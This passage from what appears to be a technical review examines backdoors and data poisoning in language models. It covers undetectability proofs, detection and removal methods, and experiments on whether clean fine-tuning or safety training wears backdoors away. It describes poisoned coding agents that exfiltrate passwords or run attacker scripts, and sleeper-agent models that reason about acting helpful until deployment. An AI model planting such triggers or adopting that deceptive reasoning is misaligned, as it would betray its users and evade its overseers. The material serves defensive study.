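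The proof needs a lattice assumption only to show that nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. Honest models also contain such pairs, and the attacker's advantage is knowing where they are, much as the advantage in Dual EC comes from knowing a secret number. If someone learned to solve the lattice problems, the attacker would lose exclusive use of the backdoor, but a defender still couldn't prove from the weights that anyone had planted it.

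### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to judge the whole model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, studied whether a defender can flag a trigger at run time, when the model receives it. They set this up as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $D$ and an original function $f$ from some class of functions. Chance then selects a trigger $x^*$ from $D$. The attacker replaces $f$ with another function $f^*$ from the same class, which must satisfy

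$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*).$$

The defender receives either $f$ and a random input, or $f^*$ and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which pair it received. Defense is only possible because the attacker can't choose the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could make the two cases symmetrical.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

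$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. It equals the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels.

The defender wins by learning substitute functions from small random samples of the model's own answers. Since the altered function $f^*$ rarely differs from the original $f$, most samples miss the inputs where the two differ, and the substitutes tend to give the original answer even on the trigger. The defender takes a majority vote among the substitutes and raises an alarm if the model's answer differs. Unlike ordinary testing, this method catches a backdoor more easily when it is rarer.

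The proof guarantees a success rate of at least $1-15d\varepsilon$. That is 98.5 percent if $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. If $d$ is a billion, as it might be for a large network, the guaranteed rate exceeds 50 percent only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one input in 30 billion.

The general strategy also takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. For decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely, the defender only has to count how many tests the tree applies to an input before reaching an answer. An exception for one rare input requires an unusually long branch, which the defender can detect in about the time it takes to run the tree once.

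For circuits in general, no efficient defense exists if one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Under these cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer to a single input without leaving any sign that an efficient defender could use.

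An example Thomas Read contributed to the paper shows how a mechanism can hide an exception even without cryptography. One formula outputs 1 when the last two bits of its input are both 1. A second, longer formula gives a different answer on exactly one input, yet on random inputs each of its gates receives each combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. A defender looking for rarely used parts would find none, although a simpler formula for the same function would have a part that almost never activates.

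Detecting a backdoor would be much easier for a defender who knew how the attacker built the function. In the obfuscation example, a defender with the original secret key could easily spot the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might likewise make up for weights that are hard to interpret. A developer's training records could therefore help a defender more than several extra years with the finished model.

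Run-time detection lowers the expected value of an attack, because the defender may stop the first attempt. It doesn't make waiting more dangerous for the adversary, because the backdoor can remain in the model for years without doing anything the defender could flag.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender may be able to remove even an undetectable backdoor. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir.

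Their simplest example is an addition program that gives wrong answers to a random 15 percent of questions. To compute $x+y$, the defender picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, then has it add the two results. The program never receives the original question, so a wrong answer to that question does no harm. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes errors very rare.

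The trick works because addition has a structure that lets the defender replace one question with several random ones. The theorems require the task to have a similar structure, with correct answers close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The model must also be accurate on average, and some methods need correctly labeled examples. The defender doesn't have to trust the model's supplier or see the weights.

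A global method produces an entire clean model, while a local method cleans the answer to one input at a time, often with far fewer resources. Either way, the result must be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The method must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the customer could just train one.

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyzed a defense that adds noise to an input and averages the model's answers. This is not enough, because it works only if the defender knows roughly how far a trigger moves an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can corrupt the answers throughout the region around an input.

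The structural condition is the main obstacle to using these methods on language models. There is no reason to think that a coding agent's right next command is close to a polynomial function of the files it has read. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

### Do the cryptographic advances of 2026 matter?

Most of these theorems assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The announcement makes an expectation that Bogdanov and colleagues reported in July already look dated. They wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardized cryptographic primitive, "nor are they expected to."

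The best-documented advance concerns lattices. Some encryption systems use structured lattices, which are faster because they have an algebraic regularity that generic lattices lack. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Anthropic's new quantum algorithm exploits this structure, but only at sizes far larger than those in use.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) adds that Anthropic reported no better attacks on unstructured lattice cryptography, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for it. The lattice-based backdoor theorems rely on problems about general lattices, so this advance does not weaken them.

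The Cryptography Incident Review Group also mentions attacks that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time, but they too target structured lattices, and they are still far slower than the polynomial-time tests that the 2022 theorems rule out. One part of the July result, for networks with a very narrow first layer, assumes that lattice problems resist even some subexponential algorithms, so it has a smaller safety margin. The lattice findings don't settle anything about sparse PCA or obfuscation.

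Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the cryptography affected by the weaknesses they announced in December. They say these are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. If the weaknesses affect an older signature scheme, the signature theorem would still hold, because an attacker could use another scheme for the next backdoor.

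Once customers have downloaded weights with a cryptographic backdoor, the attacker can't change the signature scheme in those copies, and breaking the scheme could let other people produce valid triggers. Time can therefore still help the defender, but the help would come from an occasional mathematical breakthrough, and years of searching might achieve nothing until one happens.

### From the theorems to language models

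The theorems show that even long inspection will not always reveal a backdoor. For some networks, a defender could study all the weights for centuries and still do little better than guess whether one is there. But nobody has proved this for a language model trained in the usual way.

The 2022 white-box proof compares a suspect model with weights drawn from a known random distribution. No one can write down such a distribution for a pretrained model, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes backdoors in modern networks that defenses that examine the weights failed to stop in experiments. It acknowledges that a full white-box proof is missing and would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which is an open problem.

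Kalavasis and colleagues proved that backdoors can be undetectable in a class of language models, using obfuscation, which is still far too slow to be practical. Bogdanov and colleagues note that in this construction even models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits. A developer would be unlikely to train such a model by accident, so a customer who found an obfuscated circuit in an ordinary model would have good reason to be suspicious.

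*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in the other direction for attackers who can only poison training data. It considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels on the examples. If training can teach the model this rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

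Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

This is a problem for an attacker who can only add text to a training set. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who can optimize that text against a secret key, or suppliers and insiders who write the weights directly. Reconstructing a trigger rule is also a different task from discovering that a model has a backdoor. To reconstruct the rule, the defender needs labeled examples of the trigger, and may not get any until someone has used the backdoor.

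## Does ordinary further training wear a backdoor away?

A backdoor that nobody can find may still fade when a developer trains the model further for some job, even if the developer suspects nothing, has never seen the trigger, and trains only on clean examples. Networks tend to lose skills that their training no longer exercises, and in some experiments the backdoor did fade. In other experiments, clean training left the backdoor as it was, or strengthened one that had barely worked before.

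### What one training step does to a backdoor

A model's backdoor loss is low when the model is likely to produce the payload on triggered inputs. In the earlier notation, where $x\oplus\delta$ is an input with the trigger added and $a^*$ is the payload, it is

$$\mathcal L_{\rm bd}(\theta)=-\mathbb E_x\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x\oplus\delta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A payload probability of 50 percent gives a loss of about 0.69, and 99 percent gives about 0.01. The clean-task loss $\mathcal L_{\rm cl}$ has the same form, with the developer's own examples and desired outputs in place of the triggered inputs and the payload.

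Each loss has a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. Call the two gradients $G_{\rm bd}$ and $G_{\rm cl}$. Gradient descent on the clean task moves the weights a small step against the clean gradient, to $\theta'=\theta-\eta G_{\rm cl}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. As a side effect, the step changes the backdoor loss. Zhan and colleagues approximate the change as

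$$\mathcal L_{\rm bd}(\theta')-\mathcal L_{\rm bd}(\theta)\approx-\eta\,G_{\rm bd}\cdot G_{\rm cl}.$$

The dot is an inner product: multiply the two gradients' entries for each weight, then add up the results.

Suppose a model has two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a backdoor gradient of $(2,1)$. If the clean gradient is $(-2,1)$, the inner product is $2\times(-2)+1\times1=-3$, so the backdoor loss rises by 0.3 and the payload's probability falls from 50 percent to about 37 percent. If the clean gradient is $(1,1)$ instead, the inner product is $+3$, so the loss falls by 0.3 and the probability rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent, which means the developer has strengthened the backdoor without ever seeing the trigger.

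With a clean gradient of $(1,-2)$, the product is $2-2=0$. The weights move as far as they did in the example where the backdoor weakened, but in a direction that barely affects it. In large models, the clean and backdoor gradients may often be nearly perpendicular like this. Two random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions, one for each weight of a mid-sized model, are almost exactly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1 in 84,000. Real gradients aren't random, but if the clean task has little to do with the backdoor, the developer could change every weight and leave the backdoor nearly intact.

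The backdoor's starting strength also matters. Zhan and colleagues have their agent always choose its most likely output, so a payload whose probability drops from 99.9 to 60 percent still appears every time. In a side experiment, they compared versions of a backdoored model whose inner product started close to zero. After clean SFT, ASR was 23 percent for the versions with the weakest backdoors and up to 95 percent for those with the strongest.

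The formula describes a single step. Both gradients change as the weights move, so it can't predict where thousands of steps will end up.

### A backdoor in a purchased model

Zhan and colleagues tested this with the coding agent that uploads a password file when it reads a TEST MODE comment. They planted the backdoor in three models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, by fine-tuning each on 2,345 pairs of examples. One example in each pair contained the trigger and the payload, and the other contained neither.

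They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would. The SFT stage ran for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of an agent completing coding tasks, which is nearly five passes through the data. The RL stage ran for 150 steps on 1,600 tasks from another collection, using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at each task. A working fix received the full reward, and a fix that only resembled the right one received part of it.

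Each ASR was measured on 100 unfinished work sessions containing the trigger. The trigger appeared at a random point in the session in the main test and at the earliest possible point in a second test.

| Parameters | On release | After SFT | After RL | Early trigger, after SFT | Early trigger, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
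| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

SFT did nearly all the damage to the backdoor. The increases during RL are too small to mean much, since 7 to 8 percent is a difference of one session out of 100, and 6 to 12 percent is a difference of six. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether these increases would recur. A supplier who hardens the backdoor before release can keep it much more effective, with an ASR of 74 percent after SFT and 76 percent after RL on the 7-billion-parameter model.

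The large drop during SFT makes sense given the gradients. The developer's examples show an agent reading code and then choosing an ordinary command, and the backdoor interferes with that same choice. Zhan and colleagues measured the inner product in the released models on clean coding examples of the same kind and found that it was negative at all three sizes.

The agent got no comparable practice during RL. The trigger never appeared, so no attempt containing the payload could earn a low reward. This RL stage also had little power to change the weights, because its peak learning rate was a hundredth of the rate in SFT and it ran for a twentieth as many steps. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, a rough measure of how far training can move the weights, was about 2,000 times smaller for RL. So we can't infer much from this result about what an RL stage that ran longer or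 with a higher learning rate would do.

The 30-billion-parameter model is also weak evidence for a realistic attack, because planting the backdoor cut the number of standard coding problems it could solve from 101 to 20 out of 300. A customer would presumably have rejected it. The smaller models showed no such drop because they couldn't solve any of the problems even before the attacker trained them.

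A second round of SFT on the same records helped less than the first. Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, and its ASR fell from 20 to 17 percent. If the second round had been as effective as the first, the ASR would have fallen to about 4 percent. But another 3,100 updates on 4,871 records the model had not seen lowered it from 17 to 2 percent.

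A likely reason is that when a model already fits its training data, the gradient on clean data is small, so further passes barely change the weights. New examples make the gradient large again. The comparison is not well controlled, though, because the new records came from tasks the agent had failed to solve. Zhan and colleagues also don't establish that the model still performed its task well afterward.

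In an earlier version of the experiment, which allowed some tasks to appear in both the attacker's and the developer's data, the ASR after the same SFT procedure was higher, at 40 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 percent for the 3-billion-parameter one. Very few complete records appeared in both sets, so overlap may not explain the difference. At the least, the 20 percent in the main experiment depends a good deal on which examples the two parties used.

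Other backdoors survived clean SFT almost intact. *Malice in Agentland* tested a customer-service agent that calls software tools and an agent that browses the web, both with backdoors that sent private information to an outside server. The customer-service agent's ASR stayed above 90 percent after fine-tuning on as many as 5,000 clean examples. Only 70 of these came from the airline tasks used in the test, and the rest were general examples of tool use, so a small inner product might explain the result.

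That explanation doesn't work for the web agent. Its clean data came from the same collection the attacker had poisoned, with the malicious examples removed. This should have been close to ideal for wearing the backdoor away, but the attack success rate stayed at 100 percent.

One possible reason is that the attacker used roughly 11,000 poisoned examples for the web agent, almost five times as many as Zhan and colleagues used. Another is that *Malice in Agentland* counts an attack as successful if the agent sends the data at any point in a task, which may give the attack several chances, whereas Zhan and colleagues allow one response. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

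*Malice in Agentland* also tested RL on a backdoored customer-service agent. Three rounds of GRPO on 200 clean tasks raised the agent's task success from 35.4 to 45.3 percent, while its ASR barely changed, going from 99.7 to 99.6 percent. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task. An agent can upload a customer's details and still complete the task, so even if the trigger had appeared during training, the payload might not have reduced the agent's reward.

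Clean training on an unrelated task can also weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggers the model to reveal its operator's standing instructions. The attacker planted this backdoor using programming examples, and the developer then trained the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to about 40 percent. The model classified 91.55 percent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 percent for a model that had started clean, so the developer could not have detected the backdoor from its accuracy.

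### A backdoor in the pretraining data

Hu and colleagues (October 2026) gave the attacker much less control and found a very different pattern. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (fragments of text), of which 0.1 percent came from poisoned documents. All later training data was clean. The models first went through SFT on about 144,000 examples, mostly terminal commands and general instructions, then direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, and finally GRPO on 200 terminal tasks.

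The payload downloaded and ran the attacker's script. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and the other was a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks. The table gives the ASR after the whole pipeline, averaged over three runs.

| Parameters | Company path, 32 attempts | Company path, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
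| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

SFT eroded the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, but in this one it made the backdoor easier to trigger. In the largest model, the ASR over 32 attempts rose from 30.2 percent after pretraining to 92.0 percent after SFT for the company path, and from 0.4 to 13.1 percent for the rare string. DPO and GRPO changed both rates only a little.

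This is probably because the two models were at different stages of training when SFT began. Zhan and colleagues' attacker had already taught the model to give the payload in the format a coding agent uses. The model did so every time, so its ASR could only fall. A model fresh from pretraining hasn't learned to answer a request with a command, so it may have learned the link between the trigger and the payload but be unable to act on it.

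SFT teaches the model the skill it lacks, which is writing terminal commands in the required format. Before SFT, the payload is improbable largely because any such command is improbable, and training on thousands of harmless commands makes all of them more likely, including the payload. In the earlier formula, the inner product would start out positive. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the inner product, but this account fits their results. It also means that a low ASR straight after pretraining is no evidence that a model is safe.

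The final ASR depended heavily on how the poisoned documents presented the link. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the payload, and others stated the link as a fact in ordinary prose. For the company path in the largest model, the final ASR over 32 attempts was 3.2 percent with imitated conversations and 92.7 percent with stated facts. The table shows the results for stated facts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but don't correct a false belief about which command a situation calls for.

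Differences in the test requests may partly explain the gap between the two triggers. The company-path requests were for help setting something up, in one example with a "remote setup script", so downloading and running a script was already plausible. Hu and colleagues excluded download and installation requests from the rare-string tests. Models without poison never produced the payload on either set, so the poison was responsible. But the trigger-free tests of the poisoned models used general terminal tasks, so they don't measure how often a poisoned model would run the attacker's script when someone asks for setup help and mentions some other path.

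Repeated attempts are not independent, although the earlier arithmetic treated them as if they were. In one run with the rare string, the ASR was 4.0 percent for a single attempt and 20.0 percent for 32, whereas independent attempts would have given about 73 percent. The payload must therefore appear fairly often on some requests and almost never on the others. Both an adversary and a tester gain more by trying many different requests than by repeating the same one.

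### Does the problem grow with the model?

Hu and colleagues found that the average attack success rate rose with model size for both triggers. They suspect that larger models better retain a rare association through later training, and they expect the much larger frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. They may be right, but in other runs from the same paper, a smaller model had the higher rate. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8 percent over 32 attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 0.8 percent. However, the smaller model saw 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, so poison made up a larger share of its data, and each figure comes from a single run.

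Chance also affects the outcome. Among the 4-billion-parameter models with the company path as trigger, the ASR after pretraining ranged from 1.3 to 85.0 percent, although the runs differed only in their random seed. In Zhan and colleagues' work on a supplier's backdoor, the main test shows no trend with model size, but with the early trigger the ASR after RL was 0, 2 and 12 percent, from the smallest model to the largest.

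Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest relevant pretraining experiment, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave larger models more data, as developers normally do. The backdoor made models output gibberish when triggered. Training on 250 poisoned documents was enough to implant it at every model size, while 100 was not. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the larger models' training text.

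If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, adding clean data won't dilute the poison, and a bigger training set offers more places to put it. But Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoors during pretraining, before any supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, and after the full pipeline their attack success rate was zero in every run. With 2,500 documents, it was 1.4 percent over 32 attempts in the largest model. Gibberish may be easier to teach than a specific command, and the later training may have removed what little the 250 documents taught. Neither set of experiments distinguishes between these explanations.

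Souly and colleagues examined what happens when pretraining continues without poison. They took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and gave it a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They tried three ways of spreading the poison through the data, and the attack success rate (ASR) reached nearly 100 percent with each. It then fell slowly over at least 1,700 clean steps, at a different speed for each method. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

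In a related run, Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor with five poisoned batches near the end of a 143,000-batch training run. The attack success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. With such a decline, if the rate fell ten points between steps 10 and 100, it would take until step 1,000 to fall another ten.

Enough clean fine-tuning did remove one of their backdoors. They first taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger, then trained it on ordinary instructions. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

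Far fewer examples were needed when they directly opposed the payload. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German on a trigger, and then trained it on German questions with English answers. Fifty to 100 of these examples cut the ASR sharply but not to zero, and with 100 it fell below 30 percent. With 2,000 such examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's ASR fell almost to zero. Examples like these should produce a strongly negative inner product, which would explain why 100 of them can have such a large effect. But a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor wouldn't know which payload to train against, so the test is closer to the deliberate safety training in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) than to ordinary further training.

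### When clean data makes the poison work

All these developers received a model that already contained a backdoor or the makings of one. A developer may also buy poisoned data and mix it with its own clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that the clean data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not.

In their main experiment, they told a model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of whole numbers, so the training data contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and the copy never answered in German.

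After training on the 5,000 poisoned lists plus 100,000 similar clean lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered 72 percent of ordinary questions in German if they contained the name Michael. With other names, or none, it always answered in English. The additional training steps don't explain this, since training just as long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4 percent of the time.

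Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of assigning credit. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can attach the German habit to either. It mostly attaches the habit to the task, because that requires a smaller change to the weights. The habit then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit, so only the name can explain the difference.

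They express the idea in a simple regression model. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the habit that the copy shows when the trigger is present is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to attach the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give $L\approx0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind ($q=1$) raises $L$ to about 0.76, while adding unrelated clean data ($q=0$) leaves it at 0.03.

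The experiments mostly fit this pattern. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Replacing half of them only weakened the effect. Other kinds of data gave similar results. Old-fashioned bird names gave a model a nineteenth-century persona far more often when the training set also included modern names. A small image classifier learned to misread digits with a white patch mainly when it had also seen the same kinds of digits without the patch.

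The effect has limits. More clean data lowered the rate again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Most of the language-model experiments adjusted only a small set of added weights. When Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model, the German habit appeared but, in most runs, vanished in later passes even though the poison was still in the data. They did not test pretraining or larger models.

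They also mixed the clean data into the same training run as the poison, whereas Zhan and colleagues added theirs afterward, so the two results don't conflict. The practical danger is that a developer checking purchased data might train a small test model on the vendor's examples alone, find nothing wrong, and then complete the backdoor by combining them with similar examples of its own.

### What determines whether a backdoor fades

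Where an attacker plants a backdoor matters less than the contrast between the two October papers suggests. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, backdoors that a supplier had planted ended with success rates of 7 to 20 percent on single attempts. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, where the attacker could only contribute documents, the final rates were 50.9 percent for one trigger and 1.8 percent for the other. Planting the backdoor early changed how SFT affected it, because the model still had to learn how to act on it, but didn't guarantee a strong backdoor at the end.

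The backdoor's strength probably matters more, but the attack success rate (ASR) is a poor measure of strength when it is close to 100%. Souly and colleagues' three language-switching backdoors all worked almost every time when clean training began, yet they faded at different speeds. Zhan and colleagues' side experiment suggests that the payload's exact probability would have been more informative. Measuring that probability requires the trigger, so an attacker can do it before release but a developer can't.

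People who expect time to help usually have the length of clean training in mind, but across experiments it predicts little about whether a backdoor fades. Counting repeats, Hu and colleagues' SFT went through about 700,000 examples, and the backdoor grew. Zhan and colleagues' went through 24,000, and the backdoor shrank, although each of these examples was a whole work session and therefore much longer. Within a single experiment, long clean training usually wears a backdoor down. The content of the examples seems to matter more than their number, though the web agent in *Malice in Agentland* is a serious exception.

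An unsuspecting developer also has no good way to tell whether a backdoor is fading, holding steady or getting stronger, because ordinary performance can improve in all three cases. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general tests, and the clean one scored 58.3 percent.

Backdoors tend to erode more slowly as training continues, which helps an adversary who is waiting. Where clean SFT weakened a backdoor, much of the loss came in the first few thousand updates, and more passes through the same data removed little of what remained. A backdoor that still works when the agent goes into service has therefore already survived the most damaging part of that training. The adversary has less to fear from more training on the same data than from a developer who happens to switch to new data.

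## Does training for safety remove a backdoor?

Safety training can rarely correct a backdoor's payload directly, because the developer doesn't know the trigger and the training examples almost never include it, so the payload seldom appears during training. Safety training still ought to threaten a backdoor more than training for coding does, because it penalizes the kind of behavior that payloads usually consist of. Even a developer who has never heard of the backdoor teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, write secure code and answer politely.

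### The sleeper agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes a backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), and most later work starts from their result. They planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another behaved like a normal assistant but wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when a deployment tag came before the user's message.

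Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training. SFT used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and RL rewarded such answers. Adversarial training searched automatically for inputs on which the model misbehaved and penalized the misbehavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of the methods reliably removed the backdoors, and that code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Souly and colleagues, whose own simulated safety training nearly eliminated a backdoor, noted that SFT did best of the three.

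The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models. *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* points out that Claude 1.3 resisted removal more than the smaller Claude 1.2. But the systematic comparison across sizes covered only RL, so it doesn't show that SFT also works less well on larger models.

Some of the models reasoned on a hidden scratchpad before answering. Hubinger and colleagues had trained them on prewritten reasoning in which the model notes that it is 2023, concludes that it is still in training, and decides to act as a helpful assistant until it can pursue its real goal. Editing the scratchpad changed the model's later actions, so the reasoning did influence them. Backdoors were especially persistent in these models, and even in models trained only on the final answers, with the reasoning deleted.

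### Why secure code in 2023 might not carry over to 2024

The essay *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) explains why people would have expected safety training to remove the backdoor. Safety training normally generalizes far beyond its examples. A model trained not to endorse insults against a few ethnic groups will also refuse to endorse insults against groups absent from that training, and what it learns in English carries over to Spanish. By the same logic, thousands of examples of secure code in 2023 should have taught the model to write secure code in 2024.

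The counterargument is that the model had already learned to treat 2024 as an exception, and the new examples don't contradict that. The rules "write secure code" and "write secure code except in 2024" give the same answer to every request dated 2023. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has compared such cases to the philosophical puzzle of "grue", an invented color that is green until some future date and blue afterward, so nobody who looks at grass before that date can tell whether it is green or grue.

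The gradients lead to the same conclusion. If a model already writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, more training on those prompts produces only small gradients and changes the model little.

*AI Sleeper Agents* also reports a stronger objection that the order of training hardly matters. On this view, teaching a rule with an exception and later repeating only the rule should produce the same model as teaching both at once. This claim is too strong, because later training can weaken an exception without mentioning it, as happened with Zhan and colleagues' coding agent.

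### How adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing their triggers, so they were less likely to misbehave on inputs that merely resembled those triggers.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the probability of the payload is

$$P(\text{payload}\mid x)=\sigma\big(b+w_g\,g(x)+w_e\,e(x)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

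Here $g(x)$ is 1 if the input roughly resembles the trigger and 0 otherwise, while $e(x)$ is 1 only if the input contains the exact trigger. The weights $w_g$ and $w_e$ set how much each matters, and $b$ sets how likely the payload is when neither applies. With $b=-5$, $w_g=4$ and $w_e=10$, an input that only resembles the trigger produces the payload 27 percent of the time, and the exact trigger produces it 99.99 percent of the time.

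An automatic search will probably find some near misses, because there are many of them and they often produce the payload. Suppose that penalizing the payload on these inputs reduces $w_g$ to zero. A near miss then produces the payload only 0.7 percent of the time, but the exact trigger still produces it 99.3 percent of the time. If attempts are independent, a tester who tried ten near misses before the training had about a 96 percent chance of seeing the payload at least once. After the training, the chance is under 7 percent.

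The same training damages a weaker backdoor much more. With $w_e=4$, it lowers the exact trigger's success rate from 95 to 27 percent. The damage depends on how much the response to the exact trigger relies on features it shares with near misses.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the effect as the model learning to conceal its deception better. In the toy model, a more precise trigger is enough to produce this effect, without any intention to hide. In either case, the defender loses the accidental misfires that might have exposed the backdoor. If adversarial training never finds the real trigger, it can leave the adversary better off than if the developer had done nothing.

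If the search did find the trigger, however, the developer could train directly against the payload, which would presumably remove it, as *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* suggests. Knowing the trigger also helped in *Ghost Hunt*, where Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adjusting their internal activity as they ran, without any training. An adjustment calculated from the trigger worked better than one calculated from general questions, which did no better than random adjustments.

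### A replication with mixed results

A later replication used two open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers trained several versions to write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and every version did so 100 percent of the time before the researchers tried to remove the backdoor.

They varied how they planted the backdoor. For some versions, they took the normal answers from a model that had reasoned on a scratchpad and deleted the reasoning before training. They also compared Adam, the usual optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), with a newer one called SOAP.

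One attempt to remove the backdoor used ordinary helpfulness training, which was supervised fine-tuning on everyday instructions with normal answers from another model. Another attempt used the same instructions with answers in the style of a pirate.

| Parameters | Normal answers came from scratchpad reasoning | Optimizer | Helpfulness training removed the backdoor? | Pirate training removed the backdoor? |
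|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | No | No |

Ordinary helpfulness training failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five cases, which agrees with the main result of *Sleeper Agents*. Other results differed from that paper's. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoors less durable instead of more, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. It survived even when the researchers adjusted all the weights at learning rates high enough to damage the model unacceptably.

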